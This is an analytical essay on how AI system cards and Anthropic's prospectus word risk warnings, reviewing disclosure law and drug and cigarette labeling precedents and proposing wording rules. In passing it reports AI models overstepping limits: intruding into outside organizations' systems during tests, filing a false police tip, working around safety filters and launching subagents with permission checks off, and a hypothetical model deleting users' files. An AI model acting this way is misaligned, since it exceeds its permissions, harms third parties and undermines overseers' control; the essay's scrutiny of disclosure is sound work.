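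They found that safety claims in cards are often vague. Their main example is a commitment to ongoing research into signs that users are becoming emotionally dependent on the model. This describes what OpenAI intends to do, and no measurement of the model could show whether OpenAI had kept the commitment. The annotators also had to supply their own definitions for several terms, including "safeguard", although the card defined "deception" and "jailbreak".

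This kind of vagueness is harder to check than a hedge. A reader of "the model may delete files" at least knows what result to look for. A statement that the developer continues to study emotional dependency is presumably true, but it names no behavior, so it can't be compared with a count. The study covers one card, now more than a year old, so it can't establish how common such statements are today, but its method would work on any card.

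Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and he tries to skip those. He is probably right that most of them don't need attention. But if a developer words a warning about a test result like the protective text around it, with a "may", even an experienced reader might skip it too.

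### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, a document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. In SpaceX's prospectus, they took up 38 of more than 250. Lawyers write these pages with lawsuits in mind, and they know the court cases about companies that described past events as future risks.

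ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This is the "may, and in testing did" pattern in one clause. "Have been" reports the past and "again" links it to the future, so no reader could conclude that the safeguards had always held. The sentence lacks only a number and an example. The filing also states directly that the company's best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons.

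Elsewhere the filing switches to conditional wording, warning that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". By then, Anthropic's models had entered the systems of several real organizations during tests. Philadelphia police have also said, according to ABC News, that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. It is unclear whether "could" refers to events like these or to something larger.

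The incidents partly match the description. They affected real organizations, and nobody chose the specific targets or approved the intrusions as they happened. "Independently" is more doubtful, because people had told the models to attack something. "At scale" fits worst, because the most widespread of the July runs put malicious software on 15 outside systems, which is serious for the owners but small by the standards of computer crime.

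The surrounding text suggests that Anthropic meant something much bigger, because it mentions catastrophic and existential risks to humanity. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would be out of proportion to 15 compromised computers. The precautions also differ, since disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented the July intrusions but would not stop a deployed system from acting harmfully on a large scale. This "could" therefore probably describes an event that hasn't happened.

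An investor who knew nothing of the incidents might still take the sentence to mean that Anthropic's models had never taken a harmful action nobody asked for. The next sentence Ortutay quotes makes this reading somewhat more likely, because it begins "Even if our own models do not cause such harm". That phrase is fair if "such harm" means harm on a huge scale, but a reader who takes it to mean any harmful action by an autonomous model could think it was still unknown whether Anthropic's models would take one, when they already had in the July incidents. Anthropic could have prevented this by writing that its models had taken harmful actions on a small scale during tests and that future systems could do so on a much larger scale.

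News reports quote only a few sentences out of 93 pages, and if the document describes the incidents near this warning, readers would not draw the inference. Many investors would also have known about the intrusions from press coverage in the summer. The distinction between small and large events is still just as important, because a small event that has happened is some evidence about a large one that hasn't.

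Another "could" in the filing is harder to explain by scale. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research. Anthropic warns in the filing that misaligned behavior in this internal work could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". It had already reported behavior that fits this description in its September card. Besides working around safety filters in internal use, Mythos 5.1 had very rarely launched subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off.

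Those cases were rare, and the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. But the phrase "operating outside of our intended controls" applies regardless of scale or motive, and an agent whose permission checks are off is outside at least one control. Of the warnings the press quotes, this one comes closest to presenting an observed event as a possibility. The event itself is described in a system card, which is written for different readers. An investor would have to know that system cards exist, find the right one and connect its technical description to the phrase in the prospectus.

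Leaving out whose AI was involved can have a similar effect to changing the tense. The filing states that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities". The tense is right, but "AI" could mean any company's product. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 through August 2026 that involved its own Claude models. Investors would have known whose product was involved if the filing had said "using AI, including our models".

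### The August risk report

Anthropic also publishes periodic reports assessing the catastrophic risks its models pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report covers the period up to July 15 and came out on August 14. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the September card repeated this change. The disclosures about cybersecurity tests prompted the change, so Anthropic evidently took account of events that became public after July 15.

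The prospectus and the risk report differ first in how they express likelihood. The prospectus uses "could", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero, while the risk report rates the risk as "low". An investor might connect "could" with the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who according to Nolan has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate doesn't contradict the "low" rating, because it covers all AI and an unspecified future, while the rating covers one company's present models. But an investor can't tell from "could" whether the likelihood is closer to Amodei's estimate or to the rating.

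The larger difference is in the reporting of failures. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of the risk reports but came to value them. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report reveals a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. He adds the condition that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't confirm this, for the same reason that they can't show that no results are missing.

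In The Next Web's view, the most serious disclosure concerned the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with the models.

In the best-worded sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", then adds "or may fail to operate as intended". The sentence presents circumvention as something that has already happened, but failure only as a possibility. An investor who notices the contrast has good reason to infer that people have got around the safeguards but that the safeguards have never failed on their own. The government made the same point about Facebook, that disclosing past incidents of one kind encourages readers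 to think there were none of another.

Whether the inference is false depends on why the filters were off. If Anthropic deliberately exempted its contractors, the filters operated as intended and the mistake was the decision to exempt them. If Anthropic meant the filters to cover everyone, they failed to operate as intended for eleven months, and the company described the failure publicly ten weeks before it filed the prospectus. In that case, the accurate wording was already available in the same sentence: the safeguards have failed, and may in the future again fail, to operate as intended.

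## Laws on misleading statements that reach system cards

A warning in a system card that presents an observed behavior as a possibility could violate several laws against misleading statements, although no law specifically prohibits the word "may" in a system card. Each of these laws applies only to certain developers, subjects or readers. California, New York and the European Union have rules on advanced AI models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older ban on deceiving consumers. Rule 10b-5 protects investors, as does Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 for shares sold through a prospectus.

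| Law | Whom it covers | Misleading statements it prohibits | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models, with a revenue threshold like California's for the fuller duties | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
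| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's formal requests | European Commission; 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| FTC Act (US) | Most companies that sell in the US | Material statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers | FTC; usually an order first, then over $50,000 per breach of it | In force |
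| Rule 10b-5 (US) | Anyone who makes statements connected with trading in securities | Material falsehoods and half-truths, made with scienter | SEC, Department of Justice and investors; fines, prison, investors' losses | In force |
| Section 11 (US) | Companies that sell registered shares, their directors and their underwriters | Material falsehoods, half-truths and omissions of required facts | Investors; their losses, up to the offering price | In force |

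Courts have interpreted the FTC Act and the securities laws for decades, but no court appears to have applied the California, New York or EU rules to a system card. No regulator appears to have penalized a developer under any of these laws for how it worded a system card.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 mentions system cards by name. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a "transparency report" with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in a system card.

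The law prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it. Because the statement can be either false or misleading, a literally true statement can presumably violate the law. The law defines neither "misleading" nor "materially", and a court might borrow the definitions from securities or consumer law. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes that weakened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

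The main limit is the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

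In the file-deletion case, the card left out the 40 deletions and said only that the model "may take actions the user did not authorize". SB 53 probably doesn't cover that sentence in general advice to customers, because deleted project folders are far from a catastrophe. The law could cover the same sentence in the developer's summary of its assessment of how well people can control the model, because there it would be about a catastrophic risk. If the deletions were among the results of that assessment, the developer would also have failed to summarize them. Someone who copied the sentence from last year's card might have acted in good faith, but the copying would be hard to call reasonable when the company had logs of all 40 deletions.

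A developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. Replacing a count with the word "may" without telling readers wouldn't meet that requirement.

A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework, and must not mislead anyone about whether it does. The law could therefore cover ordinary file deletions. If the developer promised in its framework to report every unauthorized action found in final testing, it would break that promise by publishing a card with only the "may" sentence, however small the harm.

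The known complaints about system cards under SB 53 rely on such promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed in May to rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. Its cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that a separate framework, which it had applied, remained the foundation of its approach. In February the same group had alleged that OpenAI failed to keep its own safety commitments for GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

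These allegations are about missing ratings and unkept commitments, not hedged warnings. They are not lawsuits, since only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty provision covers only large developers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue. The law doesn't specify whether a sentence repeated in five cards is one violation or five.

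Readers also learn little through SB 53 about incidents that a card leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the July intrusion into Hugging Face, because the law mostly requires reports of incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The reports that developers must file go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

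### New York's RAISE Act

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists nearly the same contents for the transparency report and the same ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

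New York would therefore probably treat the file-deletion warning the same way California would, though not before January 1, 2027. New York could later diverge, because its law lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If those rules can cover the contents of transparency reports, the office could require developers to separate what they observed from what they only consider possible.

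Congress could also override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to publish system cards. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and publish a summary of their training data. They must also inform companies that build products on the model about its capabilities and limitations. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

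The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a shortened version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce such risks. A developer could therefore report the 40 deletions to the AI Office but write in its public card only that the model "may" behave this way.

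The Act's explicit penalty for misleading information applies to a provider's answers to formal requests from the Commission. If the Commission asked for all test results on unauthorized actions and the developer answered only that the model "may" take them, the answer would be incomplete at best. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. That penalty would not apply to the same sentence in a public system card.

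If a company builds a records assistant on the model, the developer owes it enough information to understand the model's limitations, and a 4% deletion rate is plainly relevant to that. The hospital in the example only uses the model, so it would not benefit from this duty directly. An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices is broader in that it covers half-truths, prohibiting presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". But it protects only people acting for private purposes, so someone who lost family photos could rely on it but a hospital could not.

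### The FTC's deception standard

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices on any subject, however small the harm from a single incident. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

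Under the policy statement, a seller is also liable for an ambiguous claim if one of the meanings it conveys to reasonable consumers is false. This weakens the best defense of "may", which is that the developer meant "sometimes". If a significant group of reasonable readers took "may" to mean that nobody had seen the behavior, the developer couldn't rely on the other reading being accurate. The FTC often uses consumer surveys to establish what a claim conveys, so an experiment testing how system card readers interpret "may" would be useful evidence, but nobody has run one yet.

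Under the statement, accurate text also may not cure a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A developer that printed "may" in its summary and the count 200 pages later could not rely on the later passage to correct the summary. Saying nothing about deletions would be harder to attack as deception. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC treated the manufacturer's failure to warn as unfair, not deceptive.

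The file-deletion warning fits this standard better than it fits SB 53, although two things remain uncertain. The FTC has protected small businesses as consumers, but it is less clear that it would treat a large hospital with its own purchasing staff as one. The developer could also argue that a system card is a technical report, not a sales claim. That argument would be weaker if the developer's sales staff sent customers to the card.

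The penalty for a first offense is often mild. A 2021 Supreme Court decision reduced the FTC's power to recover consumers' money directly in court. A typical case ends in an order not to repeat the conduct, with civil penalties if the company violates the order.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has begun to examine AI developers under this authority. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that an agency spokesperson had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations. The Axios report *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety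 probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies also received such demands.

The FTC uses this kind of subpoena to gather evidence, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. With both incident records and marketing materials, it could compare what a company knew with what it told customers. That comparison is needed to judge whether a company misled customers by saying that something "may" happen when it already had. Nothing public indicates that the agency is examining the wording of system cards. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

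### Lawsuits over what developers told the public

State consumer protection laws resemble the FTC Act, and attorneys general have used them more aggressively. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it knew its safeguards were insufficient. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

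These allegations are about reassurances, but the law behind them could also cover conditional warnings, because it prohibits business practices likely to deceive the public and has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If 10,000 customers received the file-deletion warning, the maximum would be $25 million, 25 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

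Other states have focused on ChatGPT's effects on its users. Eight sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported. Florida had sued in June. Its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

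A suit by four nonprofits gives developers a reason to avoid candor. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems they can't control. It calls the companies "frank" about the danger and quotes their warnings as evidence that they know about it. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a plain "in testing, the model deleted files" will end up in a complaint. But if the company wrote "may delete files" instead, opponents could still demand the 40 logs in a lawsuit, and they could also accuse the company of misleading its customers.

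### When a system card counts as a statement to investors

Rule 10b-5 can apply to a document not written for investors. The developer or its parent must have issued securities, so a misleading card from Google could matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Shares in private companies also count as securities. The statement must also be connected with trading in those securities, and courts commonly ask whether the company made it in a way that could reasonably be expected to lead investors to rely on it.

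The closest precedent is a 1998 Second Circuit case about advertisements that Carter-Wallace placed in medical journals for its epilepsy drug. The court held that technical advertisements could have the necessary connection to securities trading if market professionals used them to value the company's shares. Analysts plausibly read system cards in the same way, since a new model's abilities and defects affect sales. Applying the precedent to system cards is still a prediction about how a court would rule.

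Even then, the file-deletion warning would make a weak case. The hospital couldn't sue unless it had also traded the developer's securities. Shareholders would have to prove scienter and show that the deletions were material to the value of their shares, which would be hard for ordinary file deletions. A card that hedged about intrusions into other companies' systems would be a more likely target of a suit, especially if the share price fell when the intrusions became public.

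### Why a prospectus carries stricter liability

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the SEC, which consists mainly of the prospectus. If the registration statement contains a material misstatement or half-truth when it takes effect, Section 11 makes the company liable to buyers who can trace their shares to the offering. Buyers don't have to prove scienter, and they usually don't have to show that they read the registration statement. Directors and the banks that underwrite the offering can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

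Investors suing over an annual report usually rely on Rule 10b-5 and must prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. Congress made companies liable for even innocent errors in a prospectus because it helps the company sell its own shares, whereas an annual report mostly informs people who trade with one another. In a first sale, buyers also have no market price or history of public reports to check the prospectus against.

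Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require, even if the document does not mention the subject. In the Macquarie case, the Supreme Court contrasted this with Rule 10b-5, under which a pure omission is not enough for liability.

Congress excluded initial public offerings from the 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements. An older judge-made doctrine still protects some predictions that come with specific warnings. But the Second Circuit held in *Rombach v. Chang* (2004) that warning about a future risk doesn't excuse failing to disclose that the risk has already happened.

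If the developer's prospectus warned that its models "may take actions users did not authorize", the company could not defend itself by showing that the lawyer who drafted the warning had never heard of the 40 logs. Investors would still have to show that the deletions were material to them, and a claim about ordinary file deletions would probably fail on that point.

Section 11 would not normally cover the system card, because the card is not part of the registration statement unless the company incorporates it. SEC Rule 169 also generally lets a company keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives customers without that information counting as part of the share offer. But a card that reported the 40 deletions could be evidence in a suit over the prospectus. Investors would cite it to prove that the deletions had already happened, while the company would argue that the count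 was public.

The relevant text is the version in force when the registration takes effect. Anthropic filed the second amendment to its October prospectus on November 10, so the wording the press quoted in October may not be final. A developer that keeps testing models while preparing to sell shares has to check its warnings against new results, because a warning that a model "may" do something could be accurate in the first filing but misleading by the time the registration takes effect.

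## Wording standards for model documentation

Laws against misleading statements don't specify how a developer should word an honest warning. US regulators and lawmakers have dealt with wording more directly for two older products, drugs and cigarettes. Drug labels separate reactions that patients have had from reactions that a company only expects. Cigarette warnings first used "may" and changed to "causes" about 20 years later.

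### Observed and expected reactions to drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prescription drug labels, which are technical documents for doctors. Each label has a section on adverse reactions, meaning unwanted effects that there is some reason to think the drug caused. The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) explains how to write this section. Companies must list reactions from clinical trials separately from those that people reported voluntarily after the drug went on sale. For common reactions in trials, they normally have to give the rates among patients who took the drug and among those who took a placebo or another treatment. A description of the trials comes before the rates and ordinarily covers how many patients took the drug, at what dose and for how long.

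The FDA discourages vague words in this section. It considers "rare", "infrequent" and "frequent" uninformative and prefers a range, such as fewer than 1 in 500. It also objects to "well-tolerated", because there is no common understanding of when a drug qualifies.

Sometimes a company expects a drug to cause a reaction that no patient has had. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) gives the example of a drug that greatly lengthens one phase of the heart's electrical cycle, which would probably cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat in some people even if nobody has seen a case. Animal studies might also suggest that a drug causes birth defects. The FDA wants serious expected reactions on the label but generally wants the label to acknowledge that they have not been observed with this drug. A doctor can then tell which reactions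 have happened, whereas a reader of a system card can't tell this from "may". The law requires the separate lists, but the FDA only recommends the acknowledgment.

AI developers can establish cause more easily than drug companies can. Patients in a trial get headaches for many reasons, so the company has to judge whether the drug caused them, whereas a log shows that the model deleted the file. The equivalent of a placebo is less obvious. It could be the previous model or human clerks doing the same work, since clerks also delete the wrong files. If clerks did so in 5 of 1,000 tasks, readers could compare that with the model's 40.

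The other differences make the drug rules harder to apply. A drug stays the same while it is on sale, but a developer may replace a model within months. Evaluators often choose test situations because they are difficult, so rates from these tests are less informative about ordinary use than rates from drug trials. The FDA also enforces good wording by reviewing a drug's label before the drug goes on sale, whereas nobody outside the developer has to approve a system card.

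### From "may be hazardous" to "causes"

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring every pack to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The label said smoking might be harmful, although the government's own experts had already established that it was. Congress strengthened the wording to "is dangerous" in a law that took effect in 1970. In 1984, it required companies to rotate four new warnings. One said that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, and "may complicate pregnancy".

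This history shows that a warning can keep the word "may" long after the evidence supports a stronger claim, especially when changing the wording requires an act of Congress. The 1984 warning also shows how "may" can be useful. It used "causes" and "may" in the same sentence, so readers could see which harms the government was surer about.

The wording "smoking causes lung cancer" is nevertheless a poor model for a system card. It describes a whole class of products and gives no rate. The equivalent sentence, "the model deletes files", could make readers think the model does so routinely, when it did so in 4% of runs. A system card has room to give the count, unlike a cigarette pack, which has room for only a sentence. A developer can also establish that its model deleted files by reading its logs, whereas scientists needed years of studies of large populations to establish that smoking causes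 cancer.

An AI developer that replaces "may" with "did" in a system card could look worse than rivals that are less frank. Cigarette companies didn't face this problem because they all had to print the same warnings.

### What AI reporting standards already cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for system cards. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point if met and half a point if partly met. To score well, a developer has to identify the exact model version, describe the safeguards that were active, state how many times it ran the test, and give a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. The developer also has to explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

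These criteria currently apply only to standardized tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending them to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Chemical and biological testing may be where the criteria are needed least, since that subject already had more supporting claims than any other when Khuu and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's GPT-5 card.

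Other standards have a similar limit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2026. The draft covers only automated benchmarks. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, published *Best Practice* (2026), which advises outside evaluators. It deals mostly with capability, meaning what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and the interpretation of results.

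The file-deletion warning is about propensity. The hospital already knows that a model with access to a folder can delete what is in it, and wants to know whether it will. The word "can" is accurate for a capability once a model has passed a test, but it isn't enough for a propensity, because the test shows what the model did on some occasions and not on others.

Another draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which NIST published in July, recommends that public documents be factual, precise and based on evidence, and that they give the date of their last update. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, a US committee that would decide whether to propose it as an international standard. The draft covers models and datasets but not whole systems, because NIST considers the practice of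 documenting systems less mature. This is a serious gap for system cards, because a document about the model alone could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards.

Few developers report the settings needed to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standardized tests. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where developers and outsiders had reported comparable results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. The tool gathers its data automatically from other collections, so the original reports could include some settings that those collections lack.

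### Six rules

The rules in the table apply to statements about a model's behavior. The middle column lists what published standards contain, and the right column lists proposals that go further. The FDA's rules are for drugs, so applying them to AI is itself a proposal.

| Rule | Already in a published standard | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Report observed behavior in the past tense, with a count and a denominator | Number of test items and runs, with uncertainty (McCaslin and colleagues); rates and denominators (FDA) | The past tense, and counts for propensities as well as capabilities |
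| Name the model version and the setting | Version, active safeguards and tools (McCaslin and colleagues) | Whether the test provoked the behavior, and whether the systems were real |
| Keep "may" for what has not been observed, and say how hard the developer looked | A statement that an expected reaction has not been observed (FDA) | Separate wording for "looked and found nothing" and "did not look" |
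| Put the result beside the warning | All the information in one document (McCaslin and colleagues) | The result in the same paragraph, including in the summary |
| Date the card, and correct it when new evidence appears | Date of the last update (Amironesei and Dunietz); correction of misleading labels (FDA) | The old wording kept visible, and a notice when a relevant review is under way |
| Say when details are withheld for safety | An independent party's statement about what was withheld (McCaslin and colleagues) | A statement of whether the behavior happened, even if the details stay secret |

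### Counting what happened

The rule on observed behavior is needed because readers who see "may" infer that the developer had nothing stronger to report. "The model deleted files in testing" gives them no reason to infer this. The past tense also avoids the opposite mistake of "the model deletes files", because it describes only particular runs. The count is necessary because the past tense alone would fit one deletion or 900.

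A developer can still distort a count by leaving out cases it considers understandable. Suppose evaluators decide that in 15 of the 40 runs the request was ambiguous and the deletion understandable. If they leave those runs out, the rate falls from 4% to 2.5%. In its advice on drug trials, which covers several such distortions, the FDA discourages companies from counting only the events that individual investigators blame on the drug, since this introduces bias. The developer should report all 40 runs and explain which ones it considers understandable.

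Splitting the events into narrower categories has a similar effect. The developer could report that the model erased files in 14 runs, overwrote them with blanks in 13 and emptied a trash folder in 13. Each category looks rare, though the user lost the files in every case. For the same reason, the FDA wants companies to combine "sedation", "somnolence" and "drowsiness" into one reaction.

When an AI developer reports how often a behavior occurred, it should count only runs in which the behavior was possible. If a model made 40 deletions in 1,000 runs, the rate is 4%. By adding 9,000 runs in which the model has permission only to read files, the developer could truthfully report a rate of 0.4%, even though the model couldn't have deleted anything in the added runs. Similarly, when a reaction to a drug can affect only women, the FDA wants companies to calculate the rate among women.

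The rule on version and setting exists because a file deletion by an early checkpoint, or in a test designed to provoke deletions, tells customers less about the product than one during ordinary work. McCaslin and colleagues already ask whether the tested version was identical to the released one and, if not, for an estimate of how far the two differ in capability. That estimate is of little use for propensities, because two versions can be equally good at office work while only one of them deletes files. The developer should instead repeat the same propensity test on the released version.

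### Where "may" belongs

Under these rules, a developer can still use "may" for behavior it has not observed and for consequences that have not occurred. For example, if a model has deleted copies of files but no originals, the developer can write that customers may lose files.

The FDA's wording for expected reactions is a good start, but system cards should also distinguish between behavior that testing did not find and behavior the developer never tested for. A developer that has never looked for deletions could truthfully write that it has not observed any, and readers would take this as good news. The FDA lets a company report that a drug does not cause a reaction only if a trial of adequate design and size convincingly demonstrates it. System cards should meet a similar standard before they offer a clean result as reassurance, by stating the number of runs and how the developer checked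 them.

A developer might prefer to define a word such as "may" once, at the front of the card, as standards bodies do. Amironesei and Dunietz follow international convention in their draft, where "may" indicates permission and "can" indicates a possibility or capability. Lawyers have suggested something comparable for risk factors. In *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* (2021), written after the Alphabet decision, the law firm Morrison & Foerster advised companies to consider a disclaimer that disclosing a risk does not imply that it hasn't already materialized.

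Such a disclaimer would stop a reader who saw it from inferring that the model had never deleted files. But it would do this by making every "may" in the card ambiguous, leaving the hospital even less sure which warnings to take seriously. Many readers would also miss the disclaimer. Morrison & Foerster offered a better alternative for risks that have already materialized, which is to state that they have occurred and may occur again.

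### The result beside the warning

McCaslin and colleagues give a developer no credit for information that appears only in another document, because they want outsiders to have all the evidence in one place and miss nothing important. In a 300-page card, however, the warning and the count can still be 200 pages apart. The FTC's view that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline supports a stricter rule, because many people will read only the summary.

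On long drug labels, the FDA begins the adverse reactions section with the most important reactions and directs doctors elsewhere for details. It prefers cross-references to repetition. A system card could do the same, as long as it states the result alongside the cross-reference. "The model may delete files (see page 212)" misleads readers who don't turn to that page, because they won't learn that the model has already deleted files. The card could instead say "The model deleted files in 40 of 1,000 runs (see page 212)" and leave the description of the test where it is.

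The rule should cover reassurances as well as warnings. A rule that covered only statements using "may" would not have applied to the summary of Anthropic's September card, which praised Fable 5.1's robustness but left out the adaptive attacker's results. Developers should put their least favorable relevant result next to any claim their summary makes about a behavior.

### Corrections and withheld details

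Courts in the securities cases compared each warning with the facts on the day the company issued it. But people keep reading a system card for as long as they can use the model, so a card that was accurate when published can become misleading if no one updates it.

Drug companies must update a label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading, and the FDA urges them to review the adverse reactions section at least once a year. An annual review would be too slow for AI models, many of which have a successor within a year. Developers should instead correct a system card when they discover a relevant event. If they need time to investigate, they can add a line saying a review is under way.

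Although the FDA expects companies to delete outdated information, a developer should keep it visible, with the date of the change, because a hospital that set its permissions according to the old wording needs to know what was wrong with it. Incidents reported by customers also need a date range. The FDA usually advises against printing the number of voluntary reports about a drug, because the number soon goes out of date, and asks companies that do print it to state the period it covers.

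The rule on withheld details is based on Grice's distinction between quietly giving too little information and openly declining to give more. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says developers' documents differed so much that it was difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a document gives no count, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld it or never had one.

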